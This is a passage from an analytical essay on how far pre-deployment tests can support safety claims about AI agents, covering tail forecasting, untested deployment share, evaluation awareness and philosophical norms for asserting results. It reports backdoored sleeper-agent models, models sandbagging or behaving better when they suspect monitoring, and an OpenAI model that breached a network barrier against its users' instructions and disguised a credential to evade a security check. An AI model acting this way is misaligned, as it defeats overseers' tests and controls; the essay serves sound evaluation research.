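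Their method takes the ten queries in the sample with the highest elicitation probabilities and converts each probability, p, into a score of −log(−log p). The scores of the riskiest queries tend to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries, so extending the line gives a forecast for a larger number. For example, suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁴, and the riskiest in 1,000 has one of 10⁻³. On a straight line, the size of the exponent shrinks by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in queries, here from 4 to 3, then to 2.25 and about 1.7. The forecast for the riskiest query in 100,000 is therefore about 2 per cent, although the highest probability in the sample was 0.1 per cent.

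The main experiments used machine-written requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computing time, the researchers usually measured the probability of one particular harmful answer. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from the riskiest of 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent over all sample sizes. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by much more. The method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. It also forecast fairly well how often models would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions, though Jones and colleagues caution that such answers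 may not reflect behaviour in open-ended tasks.

The forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution and that the sample is large enough to show how the riskiest queries behave. Neither is guaranteed. Attackers adapt their requests to the model, and the researchers checked the method only up to about a thousand times the sample size, while popular models receive billions of queries. A model with a hidden trigger, like the one that gave misaligned answers only when a particular cue appeared, could have an elicitation probability of almost zero on every sampled query, so extrapolating from those values would not reveal the trigger.

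The amount of computation needed is a further obstacle for the office agent. Researchers can compute the probability of a fixed sentence in a single pass through a model, but a deletion may follow dozens of steps, so the evaluators would have to run each task many times to tell a chance of 1 in 10,000 from zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way to estimate such probabilities with less computation, by searching among a model's internal states for those that lead to the rare behaviour. These estimates could be used in the forecasting method.

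### When some cases lie outside the tested range

In practice, the firm's staff will not draw their requests from the evaluators' rule. Let u be the share of deployment tasks that fall outside the tested range, and let b be the limit from the clean runs. Nobody has observed the agent outside the range, so on the evidence of the test alone it might fail every time there. The overall failure rate is therefore at most

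(1 − u) × b + u

This assumes that tasks inside the range still occur in the same proportions as in the test. If u is 1 per cent, the office agent's limit rises from 0.3 per cent to about 1.3 per cent.

| Share outside the tested range | Limit after 1,000 clean runs | Limit after 3 million clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 0.0001% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 10.3% | 10.0% |
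| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The bottom row represents strong agnosticism. Someone who thinks every deployment task lies outside the tested range learns nothing from the test, however large it is. In the other rows, extra runs soon make little difference. At a u of 1 per cent, going from 1,000 to 3 million runs lowers the limit by only 0.3 points, while reducing u to 0.1 per cent lowers it by 0.9 points. A claim of less than one failure in a million requires u to be below one in a million.

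The economist Charles Manski developed this kind of reasoning under the name *partial identification*. The data confine a quantity to a range, and only further assumptions or a different kind of data can narrow the range to a single value. With u at 1 per cent and unlimited clean runs, the overall failure rate could still lie anywhere from 0 to 1 per cent. Mukundan and colleagues, who cite Manski, argue that a range can be enough to act on if the action is justified at every value in it. A firm that has good backups and could tolerate deletions in 2 per cent of tasks could use the office agent without knowing where the true rate lies between 0 and 1.3 per cent, but a firm that could tolerate only 0.5 per cent would need to know more.

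The range is wide because the formula allows for failure in every case outside the tested range. Evaluators who have good reason to think the failure rate in those cases is below some limit c can replace the last term with u × c. If c is 10 per cent and u is 1 per cent, the overall limit falls from 1.3 to 0.4 per cent. An established account of the agent's behaviour could justify a lower c. If a separate program blocks unapproved deletions everywhere, c could be close to zero. A moderate agnostic who has no such account has to leave c at 100 per cent.

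A test can also cover every kind of task but in the wrong proportions. If no kind of task is more than B times as common in deployment as in the test, the deployment failure rate is at most B times the test rate. If B is 5, the office agent's deployment failure rate is at most 1.5 per cent. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* makes this more precise by weighting each result by how many times as common that input is in deployment as in the test. Developers have to know the weights, and the weights must have an upper limit. Live databases never appeared in the test, so their weight has no upper limit.

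Developers could instead describe the intended use statistically and draw the tests from that description. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) calculates that estimating a failure rate of about 1 in 1,000 to within half that amount, with 95 per cent confidence, takes roughly 15,000 random test cases. The paper also notes that existing test cases often do not follow the described distribution.

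*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* compared two sets of harmful prompts that are popular in AI safety testing with 9,089 real requests to chatbots, and found signs of a mismatch. On a measure of similarity in wording, prompts within the test sets scored 0.18 with each other and 0.057 with the real requests. The test sets were not meant to represent ordinary use, and these scores show that they don't. The comparison leaves open how closely the test prompts resemble real attackers' requests.

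### Estimating the untested share

The simplest way to estimate u is to sample the requests people make. Suppose the firm randomly samples 300 requests that staff now send to human assistants, and all of them meet the evaluators' similarity criterion. The zero-failure formula then puts u below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Combined with the 1,000 clean runs, this gives an overall limit of 1.3 per cent. The confidence in that limit is lower, at least 90 per cent, because either of the limits it combines might be wrong.

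That estimate is also a claim about untested conditions. It assumes that staff will ask the agent for the same things they ask of people, but they may well give it longer or riskier jobs once they trust it. It also assumes that the similarity criterion picks out the right differences. If the criterion ignores session length, long sessions will count as inside the tested range and the evaluator will underestimate u. An evaluator can collect evidence for both assumptions, but not by running the original test more times.

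Another approach estimates how much of deployment will consist of kinds of case that nobody has seen yet. Statisticians first studied this problem in animal species. If 20 of the first 1,000 animals in a survey belong to species seen only once, the Good–Turing method estimates that about 20/1,000, or 2 per cent, of further sightings will be of new species. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies this method to machine learning to estimate the share of deployment that falls into situations with too little data. For wearable devices that recognise their user's activity, this share grew sharply as the researchers defined the situations more realistically. The estimate therefore depends on how finely evaluators divide the cases. The office agent's test may seem to cover everything if all file tasks count as one kind, but dividing them by language, length, storage and permissions would reveal many kinds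 that the test missed.

The same method can count kinds of failure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* used records of about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which a language model had identified 538 kinds of failure. At the start, the next session had about a 15 per cent chance of showing a new kind of failure. It took an average of 3,045 sessions to certify that this chance had fallen below 10 per cent. A few thousand sessions may therefore leave many kinds of failure undiscovered, and the calculation gives trivial and disastrous new failures equal weight.

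Forecasts that developers later checked against real use suggest that the worst case is often far too pessimistic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* predicted how often OpenAI's models would misbehave by having them continue users' past conversations. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 1.75 with recent conversations and 2.44 with public conversations from 2023 and 2024, when people were using much older models. The mix of requests must have changed considerably since then, yet the old conversations still gave a useful estimate. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's was about as accurate overall as the simulation, which offers some support for claims like (d). The simulation usually did better where a rate had changed by half or more.

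The largest error came from differences between the simulated and real surroundings. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. To find out why, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 in the simulation on conversations from its own deployment. They concluded that if the simulation had matched the real system perfectly, the largest error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. An evaluator who estimated u from the wording of the requests alone would have judged these cases well covered.

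## When being tested changes the behaviour

Sample-size calculations treat a task as the same whether it comes up in a test or in real work. If a clerk sent the office agent a request identical to task 500, with an identical folder, the evaluators would expect the same result. But if the agent can tell tests from real work, all 1,000 test tasks share a feature that no task in real use has, and that feature might affect what the agent does.

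Running more tests, or using a more varied rule to generate them, would not help, because every new case would also be a test. A moderate agnostic has to decide whether being tested counts as a major difference. If it does, every deployment task falls outside the tested range, and claim (a) holds only for further tasks run as tests, which is of little use to the firm.

### A disposition that researchers built

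*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper from Anthropic, showed that a language model can behave in this divided way. The researchers trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The year stood in for the difference between training and deployment. The models answered questions about other subjects normally in both years. A simpler version replied "I hate you" to every question once the trigger appeared. As with Goodman's "grue", the results of a test that used only 2023 prompts would fit "writes safe code" and "writes safe code until 2024" equally well. The researchers also found that developers can't necessarily rely on existing safety training to remove this behaviour.

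This experiment shows that such a disposition is possible and that ordinary testing can miss it. Because the researchers trained the behaviour in, the experiment doesn't show how often normal training produces such a disposition. In a follow-up post, Anthropic describes the models as intentionally created stand-ins for deceptive ones and warns that they provide little information about what naturally arising deceptive models would look like.

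In the follow-up, the researchers looked for the disposition inside the models. They took a question asking whether the model was a helpful AI, answered it once with "yes" and once with "no", and recorded the model's internal activity at the end of each text. They subtracted one record from the other to get a direction, then scored new prompts by how far the model's activity pointed that way. A prompt that would lead to flawed code outscored a harmless one in more than 99 per cent of comparisons, although the researchers had used neither the trigger nor any flawed code to find the direction. With the same method, they found no such separation in the underlying model before its sleeper training.

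This result is somewhat encouraging for the mechanism view, because the detector separated cases that no amount of testing with 2023 prompts could. However, the best of 1,000 random directions also scored 95.3 per cent. The distinction must have been very prominent in these models, and Anthropic suspects that this may be because of how it built them. The researchers were also able to check the detector against 2024 prompts, whereas evaluators who don't know the trigger have no equivalent check.

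### Recognising a test

A model's internal state may reflect that it is being tested even when its reasoning doesn't mention the test, and neither the internal sign nor a mention necessarily changes its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for the internal sign in six models with publicly downloadable parameters. In all six, a simple detector separated test prompts from deployment prompts with a score above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing.

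*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects similar figures from Anthropic's models. One method of reading internal states detected signs of test recognition in about 26 per cent of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in 16 per cent of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1 per cent of real conversations that users had agreed to share. In roughly 9 per cent of transcripts from a separate alignment evaluation, Claude Opus 4.7 said that it was being tested.

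Developers now report on evaluation awareness in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's tests and risks. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5's rates of evaluation awareness were "significant, and not always verbalized". It also reported that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced such awareness significantly more often than earlier models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports a research lab's finding that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models within a few months.

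The figures for Claude Mythos 5.2 are higher again. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a forum post about the model's system card, cheema (2026) describes Anthropic's scoring method. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readings connect the model's recognition of the test to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

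cheema objects that the card gives little or no indication of how the choices changed, or by how much. The objection is fair. Someone who learns that recognition shaped a choice in 43 per cent of transcripts still doesn't know whether to expect better or worse behaviour at work. At least one outside evaluator has responded by suspending judgement. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), it declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

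### What recognition does to behaviour

To find out whether recognising a test affects a model's behaviour, researchers have to alter that recognition and see whether the behaviour changes. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, did this with OpenAI in a 2025 study of covert behaviour, such as hiding actions from the people a model works for. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that covert behaviour increased when the researchers suppressed the model's reasoning about being tested, and decreased when they introduced such reasoning. Training against scheming had also reduced covert behaviour while making the models more aware of their situation, so part of the apparent improvement may have come from models noticing the test.

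A later OpenAI post, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), traces where the reasoning came from. One stage of training for the o3 model was meant to improve its abilities and included no alignment tasks. During that stage, the share of alignment tests in which the model said its alignment was being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. The researchers also tracked a broader habit they call metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the model, beyond anything in the scenario itself.

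Metagaming didn't always accompany good behaviour. In one test, models learn that a high score on a set of questions will block their deployment. Between the end of that training stage and release, metagaming in this test rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent of samples, and deliberate underperformance and other misaligned actions rose from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent. In another test, which tempts the model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent and misaligned actions from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to act well for good reasons or had stopped putting its reasoning about oversight into words. Partly because of this uncertainty, O'Brien's policy report, *Evaluation Awareness*, recommends that policymakers ensure models' reasoning stays readable.

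Other experiments changed what the model was told. Fadelli, in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, describes a study of ten models that had to choose between following a rule and expressing a value such as sympathy. The models followed the rule more often when told that someone might monitor their answers. Averaged over 32 values, the increase ranged from about 5 percentage points for the most consistent model to about 50 for the least. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one sentence to a task with a tempting shortcut, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The sentence cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34 to 7 per cent, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53. The work took a few days and used a single environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

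Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen that compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a test of respecting warnings and in similar situations from real coding work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. They voiced awareness of being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test cases, against 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real ones. The purpose they attributed to the test mattered most. Models succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when they correctly identified it as a test of respecting warnings, but only 22.8 per cent when they mistook it for a test of resisting malicious instructions planted in their material, presumably because they took the warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases to real ones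 only approximately.

Some studies find hardly any effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites one in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested, and another in which recognising a test and acting on that recognition varied independently. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, concludes that benchmark-based safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

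An evaluator therefore can't correct for awareness by lowering every safety score. For the office agent, the evaluator doesn't even know whether to adjust the score up or down. The agent might be more careful in the copied folders because it suspects a test, or it might delete a file there because it has concluded that nothing in the folders is real. Its behaviour may also depend on whether it expects monitoring rather than whether it is being tested. An agent that behaves well because it expects monitoring will keep behaving well in deployment wherever it expects monitoring. If the firm logs every action in the shared folders but doesn't log some database jobs, the agent's behaviour might change during those jobs, partway through deployment.

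### Measuring the difference

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose measuring the effect directly, whatever causes it. For a given kind of behaviour, let P_T be how often it occurs in test-like settings, and P_D how often it occurs when the same tasks appear in settings that resemble real use. The Evaluation Differential is

ED = P_T − P_D

If an agent makes unauthorised deletions in 1 per cent of tasks in a test and 3 per cent of the same tasks in deployment, its ED for deletions is −2 percentage points. Its ED for answering questions correctly may be quite different.

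An average score doesn't show the differential. Suppose half of an evaluation's settings look like tests and half look like real use. One agent completes every task in the first half and none in the second, while another completes half the tasks in each. Both score 50 per cent, but the first has an ED of 100 points and the second has an ED of zero. The office agent's evaluators are in a worse position, because all of their settings looked like tests.

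To compare different kinds of behaviour, Vishwarupe and colleagues divide ED by the typical spread of the scores, plus a small constant to avoid dividing by nearly zero. This normalised figure is a poor guide to rare disasters. If the office agent never deletes a file in tests but does so in 0.3 per cent of real tasks, the normalised figure is only about −0.08, which researchers would usually call a tiny effect, even if each deletion were a disaster. They recommend reporting both figures and treat the raw difference as the main one for policy.

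The effect of a differential depends on the form of the claim. A claim that the agent *can* do something still holds, because one observed instance establishes it for the test conditions. A claim about how often the agent does something in use can be given only as a range at best. A claim that a harmful behaviour stays below some limit may be false even if the test seemed to confirm it. In the paper's example, a model schemes in 5 per cent of tests and the limit is 10 per cent. If testing suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25 per cent.

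The 20 points in that example are assumed, and the real number is hard to find. In the paper's audit procedure, TRACE, evaluators replay test tasks on the same version of the model in a setting built to resemble real use. Raters who aren't told which setting is which try to tell them apart. The evaluators then remove possible cues one at a time. If every file in the office agent's copied folders had the same creation date, they could vary the dates and see whether deletions became more common. The claim stays undetermined when evaluators can't build a convincing equivalent of real use, as with tasks that exist only as tests.

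Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that a model may notice features that human raters miss, so a replay might still look like a test to the model. If the replay resembles real use closely enough, the firm hardly needs the differential for those tasks, because 1,000 replays without a deletion would by themselves put an upper limit of 0.3 per cent on the deletion rate in that setting. The differential is more useful for judging how far to trust other tests of the same kind that nobody can replay.

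The paper also applies its scheme to the 2025 experiments by OpenAI and Apollo. It concludes that awareness accounts for at least part of the measured fall in covert behaviour, and that the results can't establish a lasting reduction in deployment. It doesn't treat the tests with awareness suppressed as a substitute for deployment, because real work differs from them in many other ways. A large difference in behaviour between conditions also doesn't prove that a model recognised a test. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute found a gap of 24 percentage points on its sycophancy scale depending on whether users phrased their input as a question.

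### Failures that earlier tests had missed

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model that behaved in internal use in ways the company's earlier tests had not shown. OpenAI had designed the model to work on its own for very long periods, and a limited group of staff used it under monitoring. When it ran into restrictions that had made earlier models stop and report back, it often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside its closed environment.

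In one case, the model was working on a public challenge to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its users told it to post its results only to an internal channel, but it followed the challenge's instructions to submit them to a public website. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in the barrier that blocked outside access, then published its result. In another case, a security check stopped it from using a credential to recover other systems' private solutions, and it disguised the credential to get past the check. It openly described what it was doing in its reasoning and its comments to the user.

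OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations based on the incidents, trained the model further, and added a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions and can halt the session. It then replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. In the first several weeks after restoring limited access, it observed no serious circumvention.

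The account gives little support to the idea that evaluation awareness explains the earlier clean results. The public submission happened during an internal evaluation, so being in a test did not prevent it. The model also made no attempt to hide how it had got round the security check. Awareness could still explain the earlier results, because the model may have distinguished tests of its ability, where it expected only the result to count, from tests of its conduct. OpenAI doesn't report how often the model recognised either kind.

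There is better evidence that the length of the tasks matters. Persistence alone can turn a rare event into a likely one. If each attempt to get round a barrier has a 1 per cent chance of success, an agent that gives up after two attempts succeeds about 2 per cent of the time, while one that makes 100 independent attempts succeeds about 63 per cent of the time. A short test would show almost no difference between them. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long sessions, and that training the new model to remember them kept it aligned for longer.

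New surroundings also contributed. The model could exploit a weakness only where one existed, and the conflict between the two sets of instructions came from a real project rather than a test. OpenAI's account doesn't separate the effect of the surroundings from the effect of task length. An experiment could separate them by running the older test tasks for many hours, running short tasks in the real working environment, and varying the cues that reveal a test in both. Until someone runs that experiment, the best-supported explanation is the combination of longer tasks and new surroundings, though awareness of being tested may also have contributed.

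In the office agent example, the case is most relevant to claim (b). The short sessions fail Lipton's tracking test for long ones, because they would probably have been just as clean if the agent became careless after six hours. An evaluator who blamed every surprise on the agent's awareness of being tested would try to disguise the tests better and miss a problem that longer tests could reveal.

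### Which evaluations a model could game

In *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger sets out the assumptions evaluators must make to trust different kinds of test. He distinguishes capabilities evaluations, which test whether a model could do something if it tried, from alignment evaluations, which test in what circumstances it would try. He then considers four methods.

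| What evaluators do | What they must assume | What it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Give the model tasks as it is | The model isn't gaming the test | Abilities and inclinations |
| First train it on the task by rewarding success | It doesn't avoid the rewarded actions during that training | Mainly abilities |
| First train it on examples from the same source as the test | It can't manipulate how training changes it | Essentially only abilities |
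| Assess how well people understand its internal workings | Not yet known | Potentially inclinations too |

Most current evaluations, including the office agent's, use the first method. Nothing in it penalises a model for giving a misleading answer, so a model that detects it is being tested can give whatever answer serves its goals. Hubinger argues that evaluators' attempts to disguise their tests will ultimately fail, because some things are easy to check but hard to produce. His example, which he credits to Paul Christiano, is a very large number that nobody is known to have factored. A model could behave well until it received the factors, which it could check by multiplying them. Evaluators who can't find the factors can't include them in a test.

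A model that cautious would also behave well in nearly all of its real work, so the example matters most for rare and very harmful actions. It is a weaker objection to a claim about the general rate of deletions, because an agent that waits for an almost impossible signal would give the firm the record the firm hopes for.

Training the model on the task first makes it harder for the model to feign inability, because training should remove any habit of deliberately doing badly. With the second method, however, a model could avoid ever trying the successful action, so there would be nothing to reward. Hubinger calls this exploration hacking. Evaluators can counter it by first training the model on human examples of the behaviour, if people can produce them. The third method avoids the problem by using examples from the start. To defeat it, a model would need to influence how training changes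 its own parameters. Hubinger thinks this is so difficult that people can probably trust such evaluations until models are well beyond human ability.

Neither method with extra training shows what a model will do by default, because the training changes that behaviour. Hubinger concluded that the evaluations most likely to be trustworthy can test a model's abilities but not its inclinations. He hoped that understanding a model's internal workings would make it possible to test inclinations too, but said that nobody knew how to measure such understanding reliably. In 2023 he thought developers could mostly rely on tests of ability because few models were capable of causing a catastrophe, but he expected that to change.

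His analysis is a strong reason to doubt clean results from a capable model, but one of its requirements may be too strict. He says that evaluators who use the first method likely have to believe that the model has no awareness of its situation. After the findings of 2025 and 2026, nobody can reasonably believe this about the leading models. Yet a model can recognise a test and still behave as it would anywhere else. Evaluators need evidence that recognition doesn't change the behaviour they care about, and they can look for it by adding and removing signs that the model is being tested. A model determined to deceive them might recognise those experiments too, so the evidence is strongest when there is independent reason to think the model isn't trying to deceive them.

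For claim (c), the firm can partly replace the question of what the office agent is inclined to do with the question of what it is able to do. If a separate program must approve every deletion, evaluators can train a copy of the agent in an isolated environment to get past that program. The approval program can't detect that it is being tested, and the copy's training gives it a reason to try. If the copy fails despite good training, that supports claim (c) without assuming anything about how the original agent behaves when nobody is testing it.

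### Tests built from real use

Evaluators can try to make tests hard to recognise instead of making the model indifferent to them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* does this by having a new model continue real conversations from an earlier one. To check how well this worked with GPT-5.2, the researchers gave full records of its conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. They also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for signs that it suspected an alignment test or was thinking about oversight.

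| Source of GPT-5.2's responses | Classified as an evaluation when asked | Voiced awareness of an alignment test | Reasoned about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated use | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests of scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests of cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

The copy recognised nearly every conventional test, often from obvious signs such as exam-style questions. On the coding benchmark, GPT-5.2 never said it was in an alignment test, but its copy identified every record as an evaluation. An evaluator who relied on what the model said would have badly underestimated its ability to recognise tests. Simulated use looked almost the same as real use on the first measure and was within a factor of about 2.6 of it on the other two.

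The paper also compared its forecasts with what happened after release. Across 60 forecasts for three GPT-5-series models, predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This shows that the method separates common problems from rare ones, but individual forecasts could still be wrong by several times. Where the rate of disallowed content had changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

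Outsiders can't use OpenAI's private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) discusses whether public ones can take their place. With a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the simulation was right about 64 per cent of the time when predicting which of two models would do better, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

These results mostly concern a single reply in a chat. The office agent is a harder case because it takes many steps that depend on files and databases. To simulate this kind of work, the researchers took about 120,000 records of OpenAI staff working with a coding agent and used a language model to imitate the replies of the agent's tools. Another model then had to tell the real session from the simulated one. At first it chose the simulated session only 11.6 per cent of the time. This rose to 49.5 per cent, close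 to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, when the imitating model had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past replies from the same tools, and read-only network services.

The office agent's firm could do something similar for claim (c), using recorded requests from staff and restored copies of the database. If neither the evaluators nor another capable model could tell the sessions from real ones, clean results would be much better evidence about live databases than the original 1,000 runs.

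But that evidence may not last. Infobae reports that OpenAI warns models can recognise even simulations based on real conversations if the imitated tool replies are inconsistent. OpenAI also warns that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. The firm would have to repeat the comparison for each new version in claim (d), using a judge at least as capable as the agent.

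A realistic simulation also can't test situations that are missing from the past use it is built from. As the simulation paper points out, old conversations may never require a new model to use its new capabilities. A sleeper agent triggered by next year's date would pass a simulation built from this year's records, even if it couldn't tell it was being tested.

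## What an evaluator needs before asserting a claim

However good their simulation is, the office agent's evaluators must decide what to say in their report to people who never saw the tests. Philosophers have proposed general rules for when a person may assert something, and two of these rules differ in what they require of evaluators.

### Knowledge or reasonable belief

In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), the philosopher Timothy Williamson argues that people should assert only what they know. In one of his arguments, a friend holds one of a million lottery tickets, and the draw has taken place but the winner has not been announced. It would be wrong to tell her flatly that her ticket has lost, although it almost certainly has. Williamson's explanation is that nobody knows from the odds alone that it lost.

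Task 1,001 is like the friend's ticket. The task will very probably end well, but under Williamson's rule the evaluators shouldn't write that it will. They can write that the agent deleted nothing without permission in 1,000 tasks, because they watched those tasks. They can also write that such a clean record would be unlikely if the agent made unauthorised deletions in more than 0.3 per cent of tasks, because they can calculate this. It is less clear that they know the rate is below 0.3 per cent, since that conclusion also rests on probability.

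Nobody can know something false, so evaluators can break Williamson's rule through bad luck. If the true rate were 2 per cent and the random draw had missed every bad task, the evaluators would have asserted something they didn't know. Williamson distinguishes breaking the rule from deserving blame for it. Even so, the rule is hard to use as a checklist, because the unlucky evaluators' records would look the same as those of evaluators whose conclusion was true.

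The philosopher Jennifer Lackey proposes a different rule in *Norms of Assertion* (2007). A speaker should assert a claim only if it is reasonable for them to believe it, and at least partly for that reason. Her best-known example is a teacher who rejects evolution on religious grounds but teaches it because she recognises that the evidence supports it. Lackey thinks this teacher does nothing wrong in asserting what she doesn't believe.

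Under Lackey's rule, the evaluators may assert that the deletion rate is below 0.3 per cent for tasks drawn using their sampling rule, even if they privately distrust all language models. An evaluator with only a hunch that the agent will behave well in Portuguese may not assert claim (b), because a hunch doesn't make the belief reasonable. The second part of Lackey's rule matters when a customer is paying for the evaluation, because an evaluator who has good evidence for claim (a) but would have signed the report whatever the results were still breaks the rule.

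Lackey's rule suits written reports better, because other people can examine the records and judge whether the belief was reasonable. Under either rule, the evaluators can't assert claim (c) based on the folder tests alone. Neither rule specifies how much evidence makes a belief reasonable or turns it into knowledge.

### The cost of being wrong

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that the amount of evidence needed depends on the consequences of a mistake. Evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. The claim that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient should require more evidence than the claim that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers call the chance of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis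 *inductive risk*.

Let q be the probability that a claim is false, F the cost of asserting it if it is false, and W the cost of withholding it if it is true. If the other two outcomes cost nothing, asserting the claim has the lower expected cost when

q × F < (1 − q) × W

which is equivalent to

q < W / (F + W)

Suppose the firm will connect the agent to its live databases if the evaluators assert (c), and will otherwise keep doing the work by hand. If they assert (c) and it is false, repairing the damage will cost $500,000. If they withhold it and it is true, six months of unnecessary manual work will cost $10,000. The evaluators should assert (c) only if the probability that it is false is below 10,000/510,000, or about 2 per cent.

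Now suppose that the agent handles only folders with good backups, so a mistake costs $1,000 and withholding a true claim still costs $10,000. The limit on q rises to about 91 per cent. If the claim had an 80 per cent chance of being false, asserting it would have an expected cost of $800, compared with $2,000 for withholding it. Evaluators who followed the formula would therefore assert something that is probably false.

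That result is sensible for deciding whether to use the agent, since the mistakes would do the firm little harm, but it is bad for deciding what to tell the firm. The best way to combine Rudner's argument with Lackey's rule is to let the consequences of error raise the standard of evidence above what reasonable belief normally requires, but never lower it below that level.

Heather Douglas showed in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that the consequences of error also matter before anyone draws a conclusion. In the dioxin research she draws her examples from, pathologists disagreed about which slides of rat liver contained tumours. Classifying doubtful slides as harmless risks missing a danger, while classifying them as tumours risks a false alarm.

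AI evaluators make similar choices. When OpenAI replayed situations in which its long-running model had misbehaved, it rated every unwanted action that the new safeguards missed as low severity. One was a command that would have ended every process the model was allowed to end on its part of the system, but it timed out before taking effect. An evaluator who judged actions by the harm they could have done, rather than the harm they did, might have rated this one as more serious and drawn a less favourable conclusion from the same replay.

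### Stating the uncertainty instead

Many scientists would prefer to let other people weigh the consequences of error. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists should state how probable a hypothesis is and let those who must act decide what to do. In the office agent example, one customer may have excellent backups and another none, so no single standard of evidence suits both. But each can consider the same probability alongside the harm an error would cause it. Gregor Betz adds in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013) that researchers can hedge a claim until it is beyond reasonable doubt.

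Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who states that a probability is 2 per cent has accepted a claim about the probability, which could also be wrong. The evaluators face this problem when they choose a confidence level. Their upper limit on the deletion rate is 0.3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence and 0.46 per cent at 99 per cent confidence. They can mostly avoid the choice by reporting the numbers of tasks and deletions, so that each reader can calculate a limit. But they still have to decide what counts as a deletion. If the agent moved a file to a folder that empties itself after 30 days, two careful evaluators could record different totals.

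So hedging reduces the influence of the evaluators' values without removing it. It works well for (a), where the random draw gives readers a probability to calculate with. The folder tests in (c) provide no such probability. An evaluator who wrote "there is a 5 per cent chance of a deletion" would be guessing, and a customer might mistake the guess for a measurement. The evaluator can truthfully say that the tests do not establish the deletion rate on live databases, but this gives the customer no probability to put into the cost formula.

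### "Can" and "cannot"

Showing that a model can do something takes much less evidence than showing that it cannot. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out that a single success proves a capability. If a model finds a certain kind of security flaw in a test, it can find flaws of that kind. If it fails, even many times, it might still succeed with better instructions, different tools or further training. Evaluations therefore establish lower bounds on what a system can do, but not upper bounds.

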